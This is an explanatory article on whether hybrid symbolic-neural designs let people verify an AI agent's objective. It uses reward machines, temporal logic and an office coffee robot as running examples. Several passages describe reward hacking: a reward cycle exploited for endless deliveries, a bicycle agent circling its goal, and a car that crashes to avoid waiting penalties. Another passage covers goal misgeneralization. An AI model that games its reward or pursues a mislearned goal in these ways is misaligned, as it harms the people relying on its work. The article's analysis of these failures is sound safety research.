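# Do hybrid symbolic and neural architectures make an AI agent's objectives verifiable?

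## What is a hybrid architecture, and what would it mean to verify its objective?

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, AI system combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols and rules like those of logic or an ordinary computer program. A neural network can turn a camera image into a decision, but the decision depends on thousands or billions of numbers that nobody can understand just by reading them. Anyone can inspect a rule such as "never enter an occupied room", but somebody has to write it, and the rule alone can't determine from an image whether a room is occupied.

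Belle and Marcus, two long-standing advocates of hybrid architectures, call the category a "broad church". *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) includes language models that call outside software, as well as AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. In the smaller group of designs that bear on an agent's objectives, people write the objective, or rules the agent must obey, in a formal language and leave perception and action to neural networks. Advocates say this lets people check formally what the agent is optimizing.

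### Reinforcement learning and the office robot

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward function. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards, so the agent should maximize the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.35 if it is ten steps away and about 0.12 if it is twenty steps away, so the agent gains by reaching the same reward sooner.

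A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. In a small world, a table can store estimates of the long-run value of every action in every state, and a classic algorithm, tabular Q-learning, converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying them all. Large worlds need a neural network in place of the table, and the convergence guarantee then no longer holds. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Reward Machines* for the best-known neural version.

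The same paper gives a good running example. A robot moves one square at a time through an office building drawn as a grid. It picks up coffee by stepping on the coffee machine's square and delivers it by stepping on the office square. Some squares hold decorations, which break if the robot steps on them. The task is to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations.

To state this formally, the designer picks a few propositions, here "coffee", "office" and "decoration", each of which is either true or false at any moment. After every move, a labelling function returns the propositions that are true. In the grid, each is true exactly when the robot stands on a matching square, so the labelling function needs only a short list of coordinates.

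The robot's position alone cannot determine its reward. In the version of the task in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a robot that starts beside the coffee machine gets a reward of 1 if it steps left for coffee, steps back and walks down two squares to the office. If it walks straight down instead, it ends on the same square but gets no reward. The written task therefore needs a memory of whether the robot has been to the coffee machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues provide this memory with a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that reads the propositions and outputs the reward.

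So the propositions and the task rule are symbolic, and the policy is neural in any building too big for a lookup table. The labelling function can be either. In the grid it is a few lines of code, but in a real office a neural network would have to decide from a camera image whether the object ahead is a vase.

### Specifications and model checking

A specification is a formal statement of what a system should do or avoid. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. The robot's task comes out as

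eventually (coffee and eventually office) and always (not decoration).

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complex example, in which a robot must keep visiting two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and reach the break room at least once. Three short clauses specify this task, and an equivalent reward function would be longer and harder to read.

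Formal verification tries to prove that a system meets a specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The output is yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. The central technique is model checking, which explores every possible run of the model. On a grid of 100 squares, with four stages of the task to track (no coffee yet, coffee in hand, delivered, something broken), there are only 400 combinations, and a computer can check them all immediately. But if the policy takes in a camera image, even one of 64 by 64 pixels that are each either black or white, there are 2 to the power 4,096 possible inputs, too many to check one by one.

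When chance affects the outcome, the question is how likely an agent is to satisfy its specification, rather than whether it will. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL instructions, defines the best policy as the one most likely to satisfy the formula. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic is the dominant way to specify language-model agents, but their randomness calls for variants that state how probable a property must be.

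### The claim and its denial

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist in London and one of the field's founders, makes the most ambitious case for hybrid systems. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025), he wants developers to repeatedly train a network, extract a symbolic description of what it has learned, reason formally about that description and feed the corrected knowledge back into the network. He writes that this must eventually provide "safety via verifiable descriptions of network modules" and fairness through requirements that people specify in logic. He identifies extraction as the main bottleneck and says it may be impossible for large language models taken whole. Extracted rules also describe the network only approximately, and he calls the discrepancy fidelity error.

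Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, treat logic as a common language between people and a network. They trained probes, which are simple detectors for concepts such as "striped" or "horse-like", on the internal activity of an image classifier, and used them to test logical rules on the network. The rule "anything horse-like and striped is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images, which explained why the network mistook a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, for a zebra. They then added a rule that horse-like striped things that are not black and white are not zebras. After five rounds of retraining, the network's agreement with the new rule had risen from 0.09 to 0.94, and it no longer classified the quagga as a zebra.

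This does improve control, but 0.94 is an average degree of truth over the images used, whereas a proof would cover every image. The figure also depends on the probes, which are trained classifiers, so if the "striped" probe responds to fences, that mistake carries over into the logic. A zebra classifier also doesn't have an objective in the sense that an agent does.

The argument about objectives specifically comes from reinforcement learning. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a numerical reward for a task like patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles is hard for people to interpret and may not match the true objective, while logical formulas are concise and intuitive. Being able to verify what the agent optimizes is a much stronger claim than being able to read the formula. Chiatti and colleagues, seventeen neurosymbolic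 researchers including d'Avila Garcez, are more cautious about assurances. They place systems on a spectrum from networks trained with no formal requirements to networks that satisfy them by design, and they call the limits and scalability of such assurances a core open challenge.

Some people in AI safety reject the claim outright, saying that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. They rely on the essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Its example is a diagram in which rain or a sprinkler makes a pavement wet and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the words that make the diagram look transparent, so replacing "sprinkler" with a random string doesn't change what the model computes. The essay argues that establishing whether a node really tracks sprinklers is as hard for a node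 with a name as for an anonymous neuron.

There are two decent replies. First, a commenter under the essay argues that a model with five unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to understand than one with 5,000, but grants that this helps little once both models have trillions. Second, engineers often fix the meaning of a symbol themselves. A programmer typed in the coordinates for "coffee" in the grid, so nobody has to discover what it refers to. This second reply holds for hand-built symbols but is weaker when a network supplies them.

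The flat denial seems too strong in light of AlphaProof, a hybrid system. As Chiatti and colleagues describe it, the proof language Lean guarantees that the system's proofs are correct, even though nobody can explain why its neural network proposes a particular lemma. But AlphaProof works in mathematics, where symbols don't have to be linked to physical objects through sensors such as cameras. Its guarantee also covers only finished proofs and would hold whatever objective the network had, so it doesn't verify that objective. To a fair extent, the two camps mean different things by verification.

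### Five checks

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, use a long-standing engineering distinction between verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A hybrid agent requires finer distinctions because its symbols must connect to the world and its policy comes from training, so "verifying the objective" can mean any of five things.

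The *internal check* is the easiest. It tests whether a specification is consistent and achievable and has the consequences its author expects, and it needs no trained robot. The coffee task passes if a search of the floor plan finds a route from the start to the machine and on to the office that touches no decoration. It fails if a row of potted plants blocks the only corridor, since no robot could then obey both halves of the formula. The check can also catch notation errors. For example, without its brackets, the conference-room rule "always (occupied implies not inside)" would usually be read as "(always occupied) implies not inside", which restricts the robot only if the room stays occupied forever, and even then only at the first moment. Someone reading a tool's list of a few permitted runs would quickly spot this mistake.

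A formula can be consistent, achievable and still wrong. *Validation* tests whether the specification says what people want. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from a well-known AI textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt. That requirement would easily pass an internal check. In the coffee task, the LTL formula above forbids the robot from ever breaking a decoration. The reward machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues stops at delivery, so breaking a vase on the way back doesn't affect the reward. Both are fair renderings of "deliver coffee without breaking anything". The specification passes validation if the office staff look at sample runs, including the trip back, and agree with every verdict. It fails if they realize they also care about coffee on the carpet, which no proposition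 covers. Proof cannot replace their judgement because, as Russell and colleagues note, nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to prove the specification against.

Suppose the staff have approved a sentence containing the word "decoration", which they read in its ordinary sense. The robot's reward depends on what the labelling function reports as a decoration. The *grounding check* tests whether each proposition is reported true exactly when its intended meaning holds. In the grid, the robot passes if the list of coordinates agrees with the floor plan. In a real office, it fails if the camera network misses glass vases or mistakes a wastepaper basket for a decoration. Even the simple list can fail, because "coffee" there means only that the robot is standing at the machine. If the machine has run out of beans, the robot will be rewarded for carrying an empty cup to the office.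 Rereading the formula would not reveal any of these failures. The sceptics' essay is strongest on this check.

Correct labels produce correct rewards, but they don't ensure that the robot does its job well. The *behaviour check* requires a proof that the agent's behaviour satisfies the specification, given a model of the environment. The robot passes if a model checker follows the trained policy from every starting square and finds that it always delivers and never touches a decoration. It fails if the checker returns a counterexample, such as a square near the lifts from which the robot cuts a corner through a vase. Training does not guarantee either result. Russell and colleagues thought much work remained before anyone could be highly confident that a learning agent will come to satisfy its design criteria in realistic settings.

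What a behaviour check can cover depends heavily on its form. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, separate step-wise methods from multi-step ones. A step-wise method examines a single decision, such as whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead ever chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within a small margin of the true one. These are the most mature tools, though the exact problem is NP-hard, so the worst cases become intractable as networks grow. A policy that withstands sensor noise at every step can also still end up in an unsafe situation as small errors add up. Multi-step methods follow whole runs and can handle LTL, but the combined model of policy, environment and formula can grow exponentially. Marzari and colleagues write that methods that add a symbolic safety component, such as a shield that blocks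 unsafe actions as the agent runs, "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

As Russell and colleagues explain, every proof of this sort shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. If someone moves a vase overnight, a proof that assumed fixed decorations is still valid but no longer applies. The requirements are also stated as propositions, so a robot whose camera misses glass vases could step on one despite a flawless proof that it never steps on anything its camera labels a decoration. People can at least list the assumptions for a robot in one office, but Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that seeks similar proofs for far more powerful systems, needs a model of a much larger part of the world.

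The *goal check* tests whether the trained agent pursues the objective that was written down, including in new situations. Suppose the coffee machine stood in the north-east corner throughout training. A robot that learned "go to the machine, then to the office" and one that learned "go to the north-east corner, then to the office" would take the same steps and earn the same rewards, and both would pass the behaviour check in a model of that building. If someone then moves the machine, a robot that finds it in its new place, and does so again after further changes, passes the goal check as far as tests can show. A robot that walks smoothly to the empty corner and then to the office fails it. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, and it happens here even though the specification and the labels were correct.

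The goal check matters to the extent that the environment model leaves things out. If a proof covered every situation the robot would ever meet, its users would not need to know what goal it was actually pursuing, much as AlphaProof's users don't. The model may leave out nothing for a robot on a fixed grid, but in a working office it leaves out things like new furniture, visitors and a moved coffee machine.

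## What can be checked in a reward machine?

Reward machines suit the internal check well because a hand-written one usually fits on a page. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, which record progress through the task, and u₀ is the initial state. F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode (one attempt at the task). The transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that are true after a move, and returns the next machine state. In a "simple" reward machine, the reward function δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a number, which is the reward. In the general version, δᵣ returns a function of the environment's state, the action and the next state, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot puts into its joints.

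The coffee task needs only a simple machine with two working states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee":

| Machine state | True after the move | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

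A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The coffee reward depends on the robot's past, so it isn't Markovian when the state is only the robot's square, but it is when the state is a pair (s, u) of the square and the machine state. When the robot takes action a, the pair moves to (s′, u′) with the environment's probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), where L is the labelling function, and with probability 0 otherwise. A grid of 100 squares gives 200 such pairs plus the terminal states. This is an ordinary MDP, so the convergence guarantee of tabular Q-learning applies again. But the machine's memory is finite, so it can't express a reward that depends on an unlimited count.

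### Checking the coffee machine

Three propositions have eight combinations of true and false, so two working states give sixteen cases. A short program can confirm that exactly one row of the table covers each case.

If the labels are right, the robot cannot earn reward at or after breaking a decoration, whatever the building or policy. "Decoration" is true in eight of the sixteen cases, and all eight give 0 and end the episode. This proves something fairly modest, because the machine also gives 0 for wandering forever. A robot with no clear route to the office therefore loses no reward by breaking a decoration.

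A graph search of the reward machine can check whether a path leads to the goal, and here it quickly finds one from u₀ to u₁ to the rewarded ending. Such a path can exist even when the task is impossible. If the designer mistypes the delivery row as "office and coffee", the path is still in the machine, but no square in the grid carries both labels, so the robot can never earn the reward. Searching the 200 combinations of grid square and machine state would expose the mistake.

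To test whether two reward machines always give the same reward, a program starts from their initial states and feeds both machines every combination of propositions. It compares the rewards, records each new pair of states it reaches, and repeats the test from each new pair until no more appear. Suppose a colleague's version of the coffee machine ignores decorations until the robot has its coffee. The program would return the sequence "decoration, coffee, office", which earns 0 under the original and 1 under the colleague's version.

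In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) apply a test of this kind to teams. In one of their tasks, three robots must press coloured buttons in the right order so that one of them can reach a goal. The researchers split the team's machine into a smaller machine for each robot, then test whether the small machines, run side by side, are bisimilar to the original, meaning that each can match every sequence of transitions and rewards in the other. If they are, the team completes its task exactly when every robot completes its own part. The standard algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of events times the total number of machine states, but running machines side by side can multiply the states. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) uses the same notions of composition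 and bisimilarity.

Reward machines can also be equivalent in a looser sense. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer reward machines from an agent's behaviour, and they call two machines policy-equivalent if both lead to the same optimal behaviour in a given environment. Machines that always give the same reward are policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can give different rewards. For example, two reward machines for the coffee task might differ only when "coffee" and "office" are true on the same square. They are policy-equivalent in a building with no such square, but may stop being so if someone moves the coffee maker into the office.

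Comparisons like these matter because people do make mistakes when writing reward machines. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, call writing one for a non-trivial task "challenging and prone to errors". They worry mainly about machines that demand more than the task requires. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron or from wood and grass. If the machine encodes only the iron plan, an agent standing in a field of grass must still look for iron, and its policy can be optimal for the machine without being optimal for the task. They instead generate the machine from every partial-order plan that reaches the goal, and prove that the best policy under such a machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the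 number of high-level actions, but they consider this tolerable because there are typically few such actions.

### A machine that rewards endless deliveries

The last check is for cycles that give reward on every lap. The coffee machine passes because its only cycles are the two "neither" rows, and both give 0. A run can therefore earn at most 1 in total.

Cycles that repeatedly yield reward caused problems long before reward machines were introduced. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a 1998 example in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting reward each time it approached the goal but never reaching it.

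A designer could easily introduce the same fault into the office robot's reward machine. Suppose the staff want the robot to park at its charging dock after delivering the coffee. The designer adds a proposition, "dock", and a machine state u₂ for "delivered". Delivery now gives a reward of 1 and leads to u₂, and reaching the dock from u₂ gives another 1 and ends the episode. The designer also copies the coffee row from u₀ into u₂, perhaps to allow for a second cup, so picking up coffee after a delivery takes the machine back to u₁. Each row looks sensible by itself, but the cycle from u₁ to u₂ and back gives a reward of 1 per lap.

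Say the dock is two moves from the office and the coffee machine is three, so a lap takes six moves, and let γ be 0.9. Count from just after the first delivery. Parking straight away earns its reward on the second move, which is worth 0.9. A further delivery comes on the sixth move and is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The robot is then back where it was, with everything later worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, as much. One extra lap followed by parking comes to 0.59 + 0.53 × 0.9, or about 1.07. Looping forever comes to

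0.9⁵ / (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 1.26.

So the best policy never parks. In a larger building with a twelve-move lap, looping forever is worth only about 0.44, so the robot parks as intended. If γ is raised to 0.99 in the same building, looping is worth about 7.9, against 0.99 for parking. A search of the machine finds the cycle in all three cases, but whether a robot will exploit it depends on the floor plan and the discount factor. Somebody also has to decide whether the cycle is a fault. In one task set by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated running robot gets a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points and is meant to keep repeating the cycle.

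Rewards meant only as encouragement along the way can be checked against an exact rule. *ViStep-RL* (2026) considers an agent whose progress is a number between 0 and 1 and whose reward F(x, y) depends on its progress before and after a step. Without discounting, every closed loop earns zero total reward if and only if F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x) for some function h. If F has this form, the differences cancel around any loop. The converse follows from taking h(x) = F(0, x). The loop from 0 to x and back must earn zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x), and the loop 0 → x → y → 0 then gives the formula. In the office, a designer who gives 0.5 for picking up a cup must therefore take away 0.5 for putting it down. If the designer takes away less, the robot can keep earning reward by repeating the two actions.

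### Using the structure to learn faster

Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines to improve sample efficiency (learning a good policy from fewer interactions with the environment), not for verification. Programmers usually give an agent its reward function as a black box. The researchers argued that an agent with access to the function's structure could learn faster, and they tried three ways of using that structure.

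Counterfactual experience uses the reward machine to calculate rewards for situations the robot wasn't in. If the robot wanders into the office without coffee, plain Q-learning on the pairs learns only that entering the office doesn't get it coffee. The counterfactual method also calculates what the same step would have earned in u₁, so the robot can learn how to deliver coffee before it has ever found the coffee machine. The method adds two lines of code to tabular Q-learning, which is still guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy.

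Hierarchical decomposition trains a separate policy for each transition in the reward machine, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This often learns quickly but can settle on a worse overall policy, because each transition's policy is trained without regard to what comes next. The "get coffee" policy sends the agent to the nearest coffee machine even when one slightly further away is much closer to the office.

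Reward shaping adds small intermediate rewards. It gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, which is known to leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials by treating the machine as a small MDP. With γ at 0.9, u₁ has a value of 1 and u₀ has a value of 0.9. They use the negatives of these values as potentials and give every end state a potential of 0.

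The shaped coffee machine fails the first check above, because breaking a decoration now gives 0.9 from u₀ and 1.0 from u₁, but shaping has not changed the order of the total rewards. From u₁, breaking a vase immediately is worth 1, wandering forever gives 0.1 per step, which also adds up to 1 after discounting, and delivering on the k-th move is worth 1 + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. In the original machine those totals were 0, 0 and 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, so shaping has raised each by exactly 1. Someone checking a shaped machine therefore has to compare whole runs, because checking it row by row would raise a false alarm.

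The theorem is about optimal policies, and training may not produce one. In one test in *RECREG* (2026), this automated shaping made learning slightly less stable and the agent converged to a suboptimal policy, while with a different scheme based on cycles it converged to the optimal one.

The gains from the other two methods were large. In the office grid, over 60 runs on four tasks, counterfactual experience quickly reached optimal performance and far outpaced plain Q-learning, while the hierarchical method started faster but levelled off below the optimum. On the running robot's back-and-forth task, counterfactual experience averaged 9 laps by the end of training and the hierarchical method about 6. The baseline, a standard deep learning algorithm that also had access to the machine state, did no better than chance after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. The hierarchical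 method did better on a second task, a straight run through several checkpoints with a reward only at the end. It got the robot to the finish in under 90 steps, while counterfactual experience took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable. Shaping helped plain Q-learning and the counterfactual method in the grid worlds but not in the continuous environments.

The methods that need fewer samples need more computation. A single office task took 2.5 seconds with plain Q-learning, 11.9 with counterfactual experience and 16.1 with the hierarchical method. With ten tasks at once in a Minecraft-like world, the same three methods took 1.3, 49.2 and 62.4 minutes.

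### Verifying a reward before training

Some later work does apply verification tools to the reward itself. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, builds a "reward automaton", modelled on reward machines, for a simulated car turning left at an intersection. The designer's priorities are safety, then progress, then comfort. While the car is too close to an obstacle, the safety reward falls and the other two rewards do not change. Before any training, Gu uses the model checker UPPAAL to run queries on the automaton and a model of the car. One query tests whether the weighted sum of the three rewards is at most zero whenever the car is in the unsafe state, so that rewards for progress and comfort can never make up for being unsafe.

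An example from Gu shows why such a query is useful. A car loses reward for waiting and for collisions, and a permanent obstacle blocks the only road. Once the accumulated waiting penalty exceeds the collision penalty, the car loses less reward by crashing. This is the endless-delivery fault with the signs reversed, and it is just as hard to spot in a list of weights.

While choosing weights for an ordinary reward function, Gu used the queries to find settings that broke the order of priorities because accumulated progress rewards outweighed the punishment for unsafe situations. This internal check led Gu to change the objective before training an agent on it. The queries took less than 20 seconds. Training the car took about 15 seconds with the automaton (20 episodes) and 311 seconds with the ordinary function (500 episodes). Gu tested a single simulated scenario, and the answers hold for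 Gu's model of the car.

Other researchers verify something else against a reward machine. *A Denotational Product Construction for Temporal Verification of Effectful Higher-Order Programs* (2025) reduces finding the reward a program's run will earn to a standard calculation in program verification. *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments* (2024) uses a reward machine to score controllers that software builds from an LTL formula. Both methods are closer to behaviour checks, and neither checks the reward machine itself.

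Some reviews of reward machines rely on a model's judgment instead of proof. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models to produce reward machines automatically, and it instructs a model to critique each candidate. The critic is told to check whether every state handles every event, whether the machine has as few states as possible, and whether the size of the rewards leaves room for reward hacking. Ordinary algorithms can settle the first two questions exactly, and a search for cycles that yield reward would settle part of the third. But the critic must also identify missing "edge-case predicates", which are propositions the machine should use but doesn't, and no search of the machine can find these.

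### Harms without a proposition

The reward from a simple machine depends only on the sequence of propositions. If two runs have the same propositions true at every step, but the robot spills coffee on the carpet in only one of them, both earn the same reward under the coffee machine and under any other simple machine written with "coffee", "office" and "decoration". All the checks above also work on those sequences, so they cannot distinguish the two runs either.

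An agent can even earn more by causing such a harm. Suppose the short route to the office crosses a floor that a cleaner has just mopped. A robot that crosses the wet floor and delivers on its tenth move earns a discounted reward of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Going round takes twelve moves and earns about 0.31. The optimal policy is therefore to cross the wet floor and leave footprints, yet the reward machine still passes every check.

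Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may forget to penalize some unwanted change, and that the policy will then be optimal for the specification but have harmful side effects. They write that reward machines "in general do not address this problem", referring to this and other unintended ways to maximize reward.

Adding "wet floor" to the list of propositions lets the reward machine account for wet floors, but it also doubles the number of combinations. Twenty propositions give about a million combinations for each machine state, although a tool that reasons about the formulas on the rows need not list them all. In the general kind of reward machine, the reward can depend directly on the environment's state, so it could penalize a spill that no proposition mentions. But that part of the reward is ordinary code outside the finite table, so the simple searches can't check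 it, and somebody still has to think of spills before writing it.

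## Can formal languages say what people value, and can people tell when they have?

Validation tests whether a specification matches what people want. A specification can fail because the formal language cannot express what the office staff want from their robot, or because the language is adequate but the staff misread the formula and approve the wrong one. Proofs answer many questions about what formal languages can express. The evidence on how well people understand formulas comes from a handful of small experiments, and the results are fairly discouraging.

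### Ranking policies in 17 languages

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. They treated an objective as a ranking of policies from best to worst, with ties allowed. They used rankings rather than a single best policy because training often doesn't reach the best policy, so it matters how the objective ranks the others. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. For each ordered pair of formalisms, they proved whether this holds.

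Reward machines, LTL and three other formalisms can each express rankings that the other four can't. Limit average reward scores a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the probabilities the policy assigns to the available actions. "Outer nonlinear" rewards apply a function to the expected total reward, so a designer can ask for at least a 50% chance of success without preferring a higher one.

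One task shows a difference between what LTL and reward machines can express. Suppose a robot stands next to a vase. At every step it either keeps still or knocks the vase over, and a broken vase stays broken. A policy is then a single number α, the probability of knocking the vase over at each step. The staff think a robot that never touches the vase is best and all other robots are equally bad.

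The LTL formula "always (not broken)" produces this ranking. If α is 0, the formula is certain to hold. For any α above 0, the chance that the vase is still unbroken after t steps is (1 − α)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero, so the formula holds with probability 0 over an infinite run.

No reward machine can produce the same ranking. Take the obvious one, which gives 1 for every step that leaves the vase intact. With γ at 0.9, the expected total is

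(1 − α) / (1 − 0.9(1 − α)).

The perfect robot scores 10, a robot with α at 0.001 scores about 9.9, and a robot that smashes the vase immediately scores 0. Changing the rewards doesn't help, because discounting means that steps after the first hundred or so add almost nothing to the score, and a tiny α hardly affects the first hundred. Under any reward machine, the slightly clumsy robot's score therefore approaches the perfect robot's as α shrinks. So if every clumsy robot has to tie with the smasher, the perfect robot must too.

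It isn't obvious that the staff should want the absolute ranking, which treats a one-in-a-billion risk of breakage per step as equal to certain breakage. LTL is also limited when neither the environment nor the policy involves chance. Each policy then produces one run, and a formula is either true or false of that run, so it can sort policies into at most two grades. Staff who think delivery in ten moves is better than delivery in twenty, and delivery in twenty better than none, can't express that order in one formula. A discounted reward of 1 for delivery gives that ranking.

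Subramani and colleagues favor the formal languages by letting formulas and reward machines refer to every individual transition between states, so the designer never lacks a needed proposition. They also consider only policies without memory, and some of their results don't carry over to policies that use the agent's history.

### What a plain reward cannot express

Most reinforcement learning uses Markovian rewards, which depend only on the latest transition. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximizing the expected sum of one numerical signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. As Subramani and colleagues recount, Abel and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea with three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of runs. For each definition, they found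 a task that no Markovian reward captures.

In an office version of one such task, a robot shuttles between two rooms joined by a left door and a right door. To avoid collisions, the staff want it to leave room 1 by one door and return by the other, but they don't mind which door it leaves by. Call the rewards for leaving room 2 by each door L and R. Going out by the left door and returning by the right must earn more than using the left door both ways. Those two policies differ only in room 2, so R must be greater than L. Going out by the right door and returning by the left must also earn more than using the right door both ways, so L must be greater than R. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. A reward machine that records the last door used can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses the other one.

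Skalse and Abate (2023) found that Markovian rewards also can't express some tasks that combine several objectives, some that involve attitudes to risk, and some "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

A defender of rewards can reply that some of these preferences are unreasonable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences between gambles fit an expected-value calculation exactly when they obey four axioms. Being equally satisfied with any chance of success above 50% breaks those axioms, and few patients would be indifferent between operations with success rates of 51% and 99%. But wanting the loop through the two doors is ordinary and breaks none of the axioms.

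Some formalisms in the comparison can express everything that reward machines and LTL can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimize in general. One needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 40,000 for a robot with four moves on a grid of 100 squares. A designer therefore has to choose a language that suits the objective, which requires understanding the objective fairly well first.

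### Duties that conflict, and duties after a violation

People also want a robot to respect norms, such as keeping promises and not endangering anyone. Emery Neufeld, a computer scientist at TU Wien, and several colleagues began with the arcade game Pac-Man. Their "vegan" Pac-Man had a duty not to eat ghosts, although eating them earns points. A theorem prover checked the possible moves against the written norms and ruled out any that broke them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the prover during training to determine when to punish the agent. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the resulting design, in which the agent estimates future reward and future violations separately and compares violations first, so extra points can't make up for a violation.

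The 2022 paper discusses two kinds of norm that complicate this scheme. The first kind is norms that appear to conflict. A driver must not exceed the speed limit, but a driver taking a dying child to hospital ought to speed. In LTL these might become "always (not speeding)" and "always (dying child implies speeding)", which are compatible only if no child is ever dying. An internal check that includes an emergency would find the clash. The designer could then rewrite the first rule to allow speeding in emergencies, but would have to revise it again for every new exception.

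The researchers instead use defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission in which a rule applies unless a stronger one overrides it. The designer can add the hospital rule, give it priority and leave the speed limit unchanged. Somebody still has to decide that a child's life outranks the speed limit, because the logic only applies the priorities people give it.

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force when someone violates another obligation, are harder to formalize. In an example from *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), residents must not have a dog, but a resident who does have one must put up a fence. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. No ideal world contains a dog, so those worlds don't determine what a dog owner should do. A world with a dog is non-ideal with or without a fence, so a logic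 that only separates ideal worlds from non-ideal ones can't rank a fenced dog above an unfenced one. People want to rank having no dog first, a dog with a fence second, and a dog without one last. A single LTL formula can't express this ranking for the same reason that it can't rank three delivery times.

Numerical penalties can express the missing degrees of violation. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a technique named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*. Each normative restraining bolt pairs a temporal-logic description of a violation with a numerical penalty. Suppose the office robot loses 10 points for spilling coffee and another 5 for failing to call the cleaner after a spill. It then loses nothing for a clean delivery, 10 points for a spill followed by a call, and 15 for a spill without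 a call, which matches the staff's order of preference.

The sizes of the penalties matter when they compete with the task reward. If rushing causes a spill but earns an extra 12 in deliveries, the robot gains 2 by spilling the coffee and calling the cleaner. The designer could raise the spill penalty to 20, but with many norms, choosing penalties this way becomes trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective, ranks the norms by priority and computes the weights with an algorithm. According to the researchers' own summary, AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), the agent is guaranteed to minimize violations over time if the norms don't conflict and it learns optimal behaviour. But large neural policies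 often fall short of optimal behaviour, and people most need guidance when norms conflict. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have since turned to agents that use deep learning, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026).

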